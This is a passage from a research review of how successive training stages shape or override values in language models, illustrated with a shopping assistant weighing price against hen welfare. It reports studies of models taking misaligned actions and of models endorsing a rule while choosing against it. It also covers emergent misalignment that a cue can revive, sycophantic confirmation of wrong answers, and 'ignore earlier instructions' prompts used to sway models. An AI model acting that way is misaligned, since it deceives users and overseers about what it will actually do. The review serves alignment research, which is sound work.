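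The other 98% of the examples favoured the opposite behaviour here, so a lack of opposing examples can't explain the rise to 31%. The rise may instead come from the original model's behaviour. Before any of this training, Qwen2.5-32B took misaligned actions 67% of the time, so the contradictory answers pushed it back towards what it already did. When 2% of the answers were contradictory, the rate was 31% with midtraining and 65% without, so midtraining still helped. Qwen3-32B was more resistant and returned to its original rate of 51% only when 80% of the answers contradicted the spec.

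### A trade-off or a flip?

A Charter choice rate of 13% could mean that the model had adopted the cheapest-crew rule and sometimes made mistakes, or that it still gave the Charter some weight but would no longer pay much more for the Charter crew. To find out which, Baines and colleagues varied the price of the Charter crew relative to the cheapest one. In the main tests, the Charter crew cost about one and a half times as much on average.

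As the Charter crew's price rose, Charter models trained on ambiguous assignments kept choosing it at about the same rate, as did models whose assignments all favoured the Charter. But after the 164 opposed examples, the rate fell sharply as the price difference grew. This looks more like a trade-off than a switch to the cheapest-crew rule, which should make a model avoid the Charter crew at every price. A shopper makes a similar trade-off when they buy free-range eggs for ten pence extra but not for a pound extra.

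Arithmetic errors could produce a similar curve. To find the cheapest crew, the model has to multiply a daily rate by the number of sailors and days, then add fees and supplements. When two totals are close, a model that chooses only by price will make more mistakes, and some of them will lead it to pick the Charter crew. This concern is realistic, since the researchers had widened the price differences in their training examples because the cost motive did not prevail when the gap was narrow.

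Checking which wrong crew the model picks would help to separate the explanations. A model that miscalculates should pick any crew whose price is close to the lowest, while a model that makes a trade-off should favour the Charter crew. If the trade-off is real, it is the closest result in these experiments to a moderate stance, although the model would also have to choose the same crew each time it saw the same voyage.

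### Models that endorse a rule they no longer follow

In conversation, the model trained with the 164 opposed examples was nearly indistinguishable from the one trained with only ambiguous assignments. Baines and colleagues asked the two Charter models 14 multiple-choice questions about each of the seven rules for choosing a crew. They also asked the models how they would pick a crew, how to decide between equally qualified nurses, and whether a company should honour a fairness policy when another supplier is cheaper. The two models showed equal knowledge of the Charter and endorsed it at roughly equal rates.

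The form of the final training data probably explains this. A typical assignment ends with a one-line reply naming a voyage and a crew. The researchers calculated the loss only on these replies, which made up about 2% of the text. None of them contained opinions about the Charter. The 164 examples therefore trained the model to choose crews differently without directly correcting anything it would say about its principles. This resembles a topic split, except that the two "topics" are making an assignment and talking about assignments.

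Reinforcement learning led to a similar gap between the models' words and their choices. Baines and colleagues used it to train versions of Gemma-4-26B on the ambiguous assignments, rewarding them for choosing the correct crew. When the models answered without reasoning first, the Charter version chose the Charter crew only about 8 percentage points more often than the control, and both usually chose the cheapest. The version that reasoned first often considered the Charter's criteria, sometimes quoting phrases it had seen only in the Charter documents, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

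A developer could make the same mistake by asking the shopping assistant about its values. After a final stage of training on thrift, the assistant might still explain why battery cages are cruel but put the cheapest eggs in the basket.

### When the later data are about something else

Later training can weaken a value without opposing it. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) used two methods to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to show compassion for animals. They trained one copy on about 2,500 synthetic documents, such as institutional reports, that present concern for animal welfare as part of competent decision-making. They trained another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. Neither set contained the test questions.

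They measured the result with 26 questions about situations such as farming, wildlife management and encounters with unknown species. A language model graded each answer pass or fail on up to 13 criteria, such as whether it considered the animals' interests and offered less harmful alternatives. Then they trained both copies on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals.

| Unrelated examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
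|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents' advantage was gone after 5,000 examples, but forgetting alone doesn't explain why the two models converged. The first 2,500 examples cut the document model's score by 29 points. The next 2,500 raised both models' scores, especially the question-and-answer model's, even though these examples weren't about animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect the cause is a difference in structure between the two kinds of question-and-answer data. The test may also partly measure how well a model answers questions, since general instruction training alone raised a base model's score from about 10% to between 17% and 20% in a separate experiment.

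The comparison between documents and answers also didn't control for the amount of text. The document model trained on 5.12 million tokens about compassion, roughly 27 times as many as the other model's 0.19 million, because the documents were longer and SFT calculates the loss only on the answers. The initial lead of 36 points could therefore come from the amount of text as much as from its form. The study used a single small model and a judge that nobody had yet checked against human experts.

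Some effects of the documents lasted longer. A model trained on the animal documents was also more compassionate towards people than one trained on documents about urban density, and this difference remained after unrelated instruction training. The effect of unrelated later training also depended on the method. In another experiment, ordinary SFT greatly reduced compassion for animals, but reinforcement learning from an AI's feedback did not.

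The three-weight model can't explain this forgetting, because unrelated examples wouldn't change any of its three weights. In a real network, the same weights are used for many tasks, so training on ordinary instructions can change how the assistant answers everything.

### When the last stage hardly matters

*Value Drifts* provides the clearest case of an earlier training stage's effects lasting through a later one. The researchers trained four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, first by SFT and then by preference optimisation, and tracked their stances on topics such as immigration and abortion. SFT changed these stances quickly. When Llama-3-3B was trained on WildChat, the share of neutral answers about immigration came close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. Training the same model on Alpaca, another instruction dataset, made it more supportive of immigration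 instead, and 67% of the relevant examples in Alpaca were classified as supportive.

Preference optimisation came last but usually changed these stances little. The researchers tested PPO, DPO and SimPO on two common datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. PPO is a standard algorithm for RLHF, and SimPO is a variant of DPO that doesn't compare the model with its starting version. With UltraFeedback, PPO and DPO changed the probability of each stance on immigration by at most 0.12. SimPO had larger effects, including a rise of 0.27 in the probability of a supportive stance on climate change.

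This is probably because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets seldom take different stances. They differ in length, tone or style, so a model can learn to choose between them without changing the stance it expresses. To test this, the researchers used the pairs of supporting and opposing answers described earlier, which have a wide value gap. They kept the stage at the same point in training and changed only the content of the pairs.

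The effect of training depended on the algorithm. When training favoured support for immigration, DPO raised Llama-3-3B's probability of supporting it by 0.53, but SimPO raised it by only 0.15 and PPO not at all. When training favoured opposition, PPO lowered support by just 0.02. The researchers attribute PPO's small effect to the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point, and a weaker penalty did allow larger changes. SimPO has no KL penalty, but its training signal fades once the preferred answer is ahead by a set margin.

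*Value Drifts* reports that a smaller β kept DPO closer to the starting model. However, the formula for the DPO optimum predicts the opposite, and Arora and colleagues found larger changes in expressed values when they lowered β. The other results don't depend on this point, but a developer shouldn't rely on it when choosing β.

### Recency, demonstrations or lack of resistance

The last signal can override earlier training, but only if its examples distinguish it from what the model already does. In the ship experiments, the 8,192 assignments always came last. They preserved the earlier motive when they fit both motives and largely overrode it when 2% of them favored the other one. In *Value Drifts*, the last stage moved a model's stance substantially only when the pairs expressed different stances and the algorithm allowed a large change.

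Older training can regain influence. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding positive text about AI to pretraining made models better aligned, and that some of this effect survived both SFT and DPO. Adding the text only in the last 10% of base-model training gave most of the benefit. An earlier account of the same experiments on the Alignment Forum, a research discussion site, describes further benign fine-tuning of models with 6.9 billion parameters. According to *Alignment Pretraining*, this extra stage weakened the effects of post-training, and the models moved back towards the misalignment rates they had shown after midtraining. If only the order of training mattered, the oldest influence should have faded first.

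Other results suggest that later training matters more. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model the size of o4-mini on extra documents about aligned or misaligned AI, then put it through a pipeline like the one for a commercial model. In tests unlike the training data, further RL affected alignment more than the documents did. In chat, documents about misaligned AI produced about as much improvement as documents about aligned AI. In the experiments on insecure code, at most a few hundred benign examples nearly removed the misalignment caused by 6,000 harmful ones, though a coding cue could still bring some of it back even after much longer benign training.

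A second possibility, which the ship experiments give some support, is that demonstrations work better than descriptions. Charter documents normally included worked examples of clerks making assignments, and midtraining on them raised Gemma-3-12B's share of Charter choices from 22% to 65%. When the researchers replaced the worked examples with descriptions, the share reached only 37%. But the effect of demonstrations generalized only partly. Two of the seven Charter rules never decided any of the final assignments, and even when every assignment favoured the Charter, GLM-4.5-Air followed those two rules only 53% of the time, compared with 19% for the control.

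Baines and colleagues always gave the documents first and the assignments last, so their main result can't separate the effect of form from the effect of order. The animal study suggests the opposite pattern, since documents initially had a much stronger effect than demonstrations, but the unequal amounts of text make that hard to interpret.

Lack of resistance best explains the size of the drop from 90% to 13%, since ambiguous assignments gave the Charter no protection. It also fits the mixture with 10% on each side, where neither motive prevailed through midtraining. The Qwen2.5 result shows the limits of this explanation, because a small opposed signal can overcome a large resisting one if it pushes the model towards an old habit.

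The order of training may have a lasting effect even if developers later mix the data. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a model on six datasets in succession and found that its activations revealed the order in which it had learned them. After 30 more passes over all six datasets together, a simple classifier could still tell items in the first dataset from items in the last with about 60% accuracy. Its accuracy had been between 80% and more than 90% before the mixed training, and guessing would give 50%. This suggests that training on thrift, then welfare, then a mixture may not produce quite the same model as training on the mixture from the start, though it doesn't show that the model behaved differently towards older material.

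An experiment on thrift and welfare could separate the three explanations. A developer would write documents and example answers of equal total length for each value, then train models with every combination of order and form. If the later value usually won, recency would be the main factor. If the value taught through example answers won in either order, form would matter more. Repeating the runs with some of the earlier value's examples mixed into the final stage would measure resistance. In the three-weight model, even a small share of thrift examples during the welfare stage would eventually return the assistant to choosing the cheapest kettle 99% of the time, without changing what it cooks for dinner.

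## Can a model be trained to hold a moderate stance?

A developer can probably make a model moderate by training it on moderate answers. Most methods for handling conflicting values aim for something else, such as making the model agree equally often with both sides, letting users choose a side, reducing interference during training, or applying each value only to its own topic.

### Training on moderate answers

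For the egg question, the developer could replace the contradictory answers with ones that recommend free-range eggs if they cost up to a pound more than cage eggs, and cage eggs otherwise. SFT would then train the model on only one answer at each price, and a model that switched sides would have a higher loss.

The people who write the answers have to agree on the rule. If half of them would pay up to 50 pence extra and the other half up to £1.50, their answers conflict when the price difference is between those amounts, and the best SFT model switches sides in that range. The developer should also delete the one-sided answers, because SFT would keep reproducing them. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* introduces a measure of how much separate preferences conflict, which could help the developer find the one-sided answers.

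DPO needs less agreement, as long as the compromise is among the answers annotators compare. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer the compromise to the cage-egg answer and 80% prefer it to the free-range answer. With β at 0.1, the optimum multiplies the odds of the compromise against each of the others by 4¹⁰, or about a million. Even if the compromise starts with a probability of 0.1%, it ends up above 99%, through the same amplification that nearly eliminates a 40% minority.

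To teach a general trade-off, the developer would need examples on several topics, because a rule about eggs doesn't determine what to do about rats. The examples would also need to include price differences both above and below the limit. If free-range eggs were only slightly more expensive in every example, "always buy free-range" would fit the data just as well.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, come closest to comparing a balanced model with one trained on a mixture of one-sided answers. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on answers to political prompts, each written from a progressive or conservative viewpoint that was either strong or moderate. They then tested the model on 1,350 pairs of new prompts. The prompts in each pair approached the same topic from opposite political perspectives, and another language model judged whether the fine-tuned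 model treated the two sides alike. It scored 49.8% for even-handedness, compared with 82.0% for the original model.

In another version, each training prompt carried a label naming the viewpoint of its answer. When the researchers tested the model with the label "UNBIASED", which had not appeared in training, the score rose to 64.8%. With randomly assigned labels, the score was 49.4%, so the model had learned what the labels meant. Correct labels recovered a little under half of the lost even-handedness, but leaving out the one-sided answers would have been better.

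Harris and colleagues didn't train a version of the model on balanced answers. The original model is only a stand-in for such a version, and it has whatever habits its developer taught it. The judge was also from the same model family as the one that wrote the training answers, which may have affected the scores. And a model can be even-handed by arguing equally well for whichever side a prompt favours, without holding a moderate stance of its own.

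A model may also write balanced text without becoming moderate in other ways. In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), an instruction-tuned model responded to all 84 open-ended political prompts with neutral text that covered several perspectives. On the paper's separate measure of partisanship, the model had moved towards the centre but still leaned slightly to the right. Listing perspectives isn't an option when the model has to choose, as a shopping assistant does when it adds a box of eggs to the basket.

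Developers can also state a rule in the system prompt, which requires no further training. Liu et al. (2026), in *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*, found that detailed value orderings in the system prompt improved models' agreement with a target ranking by 14%. But a ranking only determines which value takes priority. For a compromise on eggs, the prompt would also have to specify how much extra to pay.

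### Agreeing equally with two groups

Another approach is to balance the one-sided data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, chose survey questions whose most common answer differed between two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. They varied one group's share of the training answers from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using SFT alone or SFT followed by DPO, GRPO or both. They then counted how often each model's most probable answer matched each group's.

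On questions that the training data covered, models trained on uneven mixtures were more one-sided than their data. Recording only the most probable answer can cause this by itself, but the effect remained when the researchers used the full probabilities. The SFT optimum doesn't explain this result. When the models reasoned before answering, their scores stayed close to the proportions in the data.

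Equal mixtures of the two groups' data usually led to roughly equal agreement with each group, but this isn't the same as moderation. The score ignores any answer that matches neither group's. If one group mostly answers "very harmful" and the other "somewhat helpful", an answer of "somewhat harmful" isn't counted, although it lies between the two. Such answers were rare on questions that the training data covered. Averaged over all the mixtures, they made up at most 2.5% of answers in every case but one, which had 8.5%. On other questions, they made up 8% to 19%. This fits the conjecture that moderation appears first where the data don't specify an answer, but ordinary mistakes would produce the same pattern.

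The training method determined whether balanced data could correct an existing political leaning. Liu, Xu and colleagues started from eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B whose answers ranged from fully Republican to almost fully Democratic. A second round of SFT on a roughly even mixture made all of them agree equally with both parties. DPO on an even mixture left them close to where they had started, as the DPO formula predicts when preferences are evenly split. With some training sequences that included GRPO, no mixture could make certain starting models agree equally with both parties.

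Equal agreement could also be fragile. The researchers tried to change the models' answers with prompts that either attributed the opposing group's answer to a source or told the model to ignore earlier instructions and choose that answer. The table shows how often models trained in two stages changed to the opposing group's answer.

| Leaning after first stage | Leaning after second stage | Source endorses the opposing answer | Instruction to choose the opposing answer |
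|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 21% | 58% |
| Republican | Neutral | 4% | 7% |
| Democratic | Neutral | 1% | 5% |
| Republican | Republican | 0% | 2% |
| Democratic | Democratic | 2% | 14% |

The models that were neutral after both stages were the easiest to sway. Those that had leaned to one side before becoming neutral mostly resisted the prompts, but further fine-tuning on the opposing group's answers still changed 28% to 39% of their answers. Two models with the same balanced score can therefore respond quite differently when a user tries to sway them.

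### Taking either side on request

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, train on both sides of a conflict so that one model can serve people who disagree. They call the method Preference-Paired Fine-Tuning (PFT). It uses two examples for each scenario x, with opposed preferences p₊ and p₋ stated in the prompt and a matching answer to each. The loss is

λ₊ ℓ(x, p₊, y₊) + λ₋ ℓ(x, p₋, y₋), where ℓ is the usual SFT loss.

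For the egg question, one prompt would say that the user cares most about price, and the other that the user cares most about the hens. The two examples don't contradict each other because their prompts differ, so a sufficiently flexible model can minimise both terms at once. Any positive weights λ₊ and λ₋ therefore lead to the same optimum and don't set a compromise between the values. In a test on one model, accuracy was poor when either weight was zero, but even a small weight improved it a lot on the corresponding side.

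PFT computes each update from both examples together. If training took a step on one example and then the other, an extra term proportional to the square of the step size would make the result depend slightly on their order. In the earlier one-parameter example, combined updates would settle at exactly zero.

To test the method, Wang, Lin and colleagues had GPT-4o write Value Conflict Dilemma, a dataset of everyday dilemmas. It covers four pairs of preferences: taking or avoiding risks, competing or collaborating, immediate or delayed gratification, and intuitive or analytical decisions. Each dilemma has two to five options, each labeled with one side of the pair. The model receives a preference and picks an option, and its accuracy is the share of dilemmas in which that option has the requested label. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with A and B as the two sides of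 each pair.

| Training | Accuracy when asked for side A | Accuracy when asked for side B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 55.5% | 51.9% |
| SFT on side A | 94.2% | 64.4% | 79.3% |
| SFT on side B | 66.6% | 88.3% | 77.4% |
| SFT on both sides | 90.1% | 83.1% | 86.6% |
| PFT | 91.7% | 86.0% | 88.9% |

For this model, most of the improvement came from including both sides in the data, and the paired loss added only about two points. The paired loss made more difference for Qwen2.5-7B, where ordinary SFT on both sides reduced the average from 66.0% to 59.8% and PFT raised it to 75.0%.

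The paper's headline accuracy of 96.67% comes from a second dataset, on which ordinary SFT with both sides reached the same figure. The dataset's three pairs of behaviours are making things up or being accurate, seeking short-term or long-term reward, and being agreeable or truthful. The figure therefore measures how reliably the model picks the requested kind of option, not whether it can weigh two values against each other or how it answers when nobody states a preference.

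Wang, Lin and colleagues also argue mathematically that training on opposed preferences helps with preferences in between. Their proof bounds the error for an in-between preference by the error for the nearest trained one, plus a term that grows with the distance between them. The proof assumes that the two preferences have the same correct answers, and the researchers note in a footnote that it needs a further assumption if the answers differ. But for a shopper who cares equally about price and hen welfare, the correct answer may well be a compromise that neither trained preference would produce.

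An earlier experiment used party names in much the same way. Stammbach, Widmer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints*, trained Llama 3 8B on about 100,000 comments by candidates for the Swiss national parliament. Each prompt included a party's name and a political question. In each training pair, the preferred comment came from that party and the rejected one was another party's comment on the same question.

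ChatGPT gave nearly the same progressive answer for all four major parties when asked whether the state should do more for equal educational opportunities. The trained model gave a different answer for each party, in line with that party's position. Across questions, the trained model's answers for different parties had about half as much word overlap as ChatGPT's, and people preferred the trained model's answers in around 60% of comparisons.

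Stammbach and colleagues then produced a balanced answer by generating one answer for each party and having GPT-4o summarise them. A similar method could combine a thrifty answer and a welfare-minded one from the shopping assistant. The summarising model's own leanings could affect the result. The method also uses one answer from each party, however many people vote for that party.

### Correcting conflicting gradients

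Gradient-correction methods change the update when one objective's gradient conflicts with another's. Conflict-averse gradient descent, developed for training one network on several tasks, starts from a weighted average of the gradients, g₀. It then searches within a distance c‖g₀‖ of g₀, where c is less than 1, for the update that gives the least-improved objective the largest gain.

Suppose a model has two weights, with a thrift gradient of (3, 0) and a welfare gradient of (−1, 1). Their average is (1, 0.5), and its inner product with the welfare gradient is −0.5, so a small step based on the average lowers the thrift loss but raises the welfare loss. With c = 0.4, the corrected gradient is about (0.68, 0.82). Its inner products with the thrift and welfare gradients are about 2.05 and 0.13, so a small step based on it lowers both losses.

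The correction can go too far when a user gives one objective much less weight than the other. The correction is based on a weighted mixture of the objectives' gradients, and an objective the user weighted at 0.2 might have a much larger weight in that mixture. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) prevent this in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* by capping each objective's weight in the correction at the user's weight. They apply the capped version to DPO losses and call the method RACO.

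RACO provably settles only at points where no small step would lower all the losses at once. Many different points can meet this condition. In the one-parameter example, where thrift pulls w towards +1 and welfare pulls it towards −1, every value from −1 to +1 meets it, including the two completely one-sided ones. The gradient of the user-weighted sum of the losses must also be zero where RACO settles, so the person who sets the weights chooses the trade-off. In the example, equal weights lead to w = 0, and weights of 0.8 for thrift and 0.2 for welfare lead to w = 0.6.

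In this example, ordinary training on the weighted sum ends at the same point. Correction can change the path training takes, and in a real network, which has many critical points, it may also change which critical point training reaches. But correction can't produce a compromise between two directly opposed answers. If the thrift objective, weighted 0.6, prefers the cage-egg answer and the welfare objective, weighted 0.4, prefers the free-range one, the DPO optimum is the same as for a 60/40 vote in favor of the cage-egg answer.

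Chen, Li and colleagues tested RACO on 92,858 pairs of summaries, measuring quality by human ratings and conciseness by length. In 60% of the pairs, the better summary was longer. With the objectives weighted 0.8 and 0.2, two other methods generally improved the more heavily weighted objective but worsened the other, while RACO improved both. This conflict is milder than the one over eggs, because a summary can be both good and short.

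They also trained models to be both helpful and harmless. GPT-5.1 then compared these models' answers with those from the same two rival methods, giving priority to harmlessness. RACO won more than half the time in 18 of 24 comparisons, with win rates from 43% to 79%. The percentages are all consistent with a test of 166 answers, which would give each a margin of error of about eight points, so many individual differences are uncertain. A better average on two objectives also doesn't show whether a model makes the same trade-off in every answer.

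### Keeping a signal on its own topic

A developer may want thrift to affect only shopping answers. The usual approach is to add data on other topics, but this can merely hide thrift's effect on those topics until a cue triggers it.

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice and tried to keep it well behaved on everything else with only about 300 examples of good behaviour. Mixing these examples into the training data slightly reduced general alignment. Giving them more weight improved alignment, but the model then learned the medical task less well. A KL penalty, which kept the model's output on the 300 examples close to the original model's, gave a better trade-off between the two, as did DPO on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers.

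In the second experiment, the researchers trained a small Gemma model on problems about greatest common divisors. In some problems, the user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and asked for confirmation. The model got better at mathematics but also began confirming wrong answers, including some about capital cities and medicine. They then added examples in which the assistant corrected mistakes about capital cities. The best method here removed the part of each mathematics update that pointed along the gradient of these examples. The results varied widely across six training runs, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

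The added examples worked best on topics close to their own. Azarbal and colleagues taught a model to assign colours to points according to a word shown with them, then reversed the colours for words about positive emotions. Accuracy on every other category fell to zero. Adding examples with words from one other category restored accuracy in that category and, with enough words, often in further categories too. Accuracy recovered most slowly for negative emotions, the category closest to the reversed one. By analogy, thrift may be hardest to keep out of the topics closest to shopping, such as household budgets.

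Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues compared similar methods on four kinds of harmful data in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2026). They mixed in ordinary instruction data at rates between 1% and 50%. Random examples let the models learn their tasks but only partly prevented broad misalignment, and large amounts made the answers less coherent. A KL penalty prevented the misalignment more effectively but interfered with an arithmetic task that required behaviour unlike the original model's. Unlike the penalty that Azarbal and colleagues used, this one applied to the task data themselves, which probably made it more restrictive.

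In the best method overall, Kaczér and colleagues chose which examples to add by comparing each example's loss under deliberately misaligned models with its loss under an aligned model, favouring those with a large relative gap. Many of the top-ranked answers were refusals, which made the trained models less coherent, so the researchers filtered them out. A developer could adapt this method to thrift by training a thrift-only model and choosing the non-shopping examples that it predicts much worse than the original model does.

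The source of the added examples also matters. In another experiment, Liu, Xu and colleagues had opinionated models answer 5,000 ordinary questions, such as mathematics problems, and trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up their teachers' political, educational or religious leanings, although none of the questions asked for an opinion. Seemingly neutral examples written by a thrifty assistant could therefore make a model trained on them more thrifty.

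Even perfect containment only preserves the original model's stance outside the home topic, and that stance may not be moderate. For example, Zhang, Yang and colleagues found that the four models they studied generally leaned left before any political fine-tuning.

### Balance or a range of views?

Researchers also disagree about which result to aim for. Sixty of the hundred people in the egg example chose cage eggs. A model that agreed equally with both groups would recommend cage eggs in 50% of its answers, and a model that reflected the spread of opinion would recommend them in 60%. A model with a moderate stance would recommend the same price limit every time.

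Liu, Xu and colleagues argue that a model used by people with diverse values shouldn't systematically favour either group, because it may then represent the other group's opinions poorly. A model with a single moderate stance also treats everyone who asks the same question alike, and a developer can check that stance before release. But the compromise may be one that nobody holds, like the average of 40 pence in the earlier example. Someone also has to choose the price limit, and a moderate tone can make it less obvious that this choice is a value judgement.

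Xiao et al. and Yao et al. designed methods to make a model's answers reflect the distribution of people's preferences. This keeps minority views from disappearing, and researchers need it when they use a model to predict survey results. It works less well for an individual user, who would get one side's advice at random and wouldn't learn that people disagree.

A model can instead describe the disagreement within each answer. Stammbach and colleagues list this as one of three possible policies for political questions. The other two are refusing to answer and letting the model take a side, as long as its provider discloses the side or the user chooses it. Letting the user choose preserves a range of views without leaving each person's answer to chance.

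*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) rejects equal balance as a target. It argues that real political neutrality is impossible, since giving every opinion equal room could even violate constitutions or human rights, and recommends that developers document their training data instead. This is a strong objection to balancing every possible pair of opinions, and equally to models that reproduce whatever people believe. It is weaker for the egg question, where both views are legitimate.

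The right goal may depend on what the assistant does. If it only gives advice, it can explain the disagreement and ask the shopper whether price or the hens' welfare matters more. If it places the order itself, it needs a rule for shoppers who haven't stated a preference. Publishing the price limit would at least let those shoppers see how it decides.
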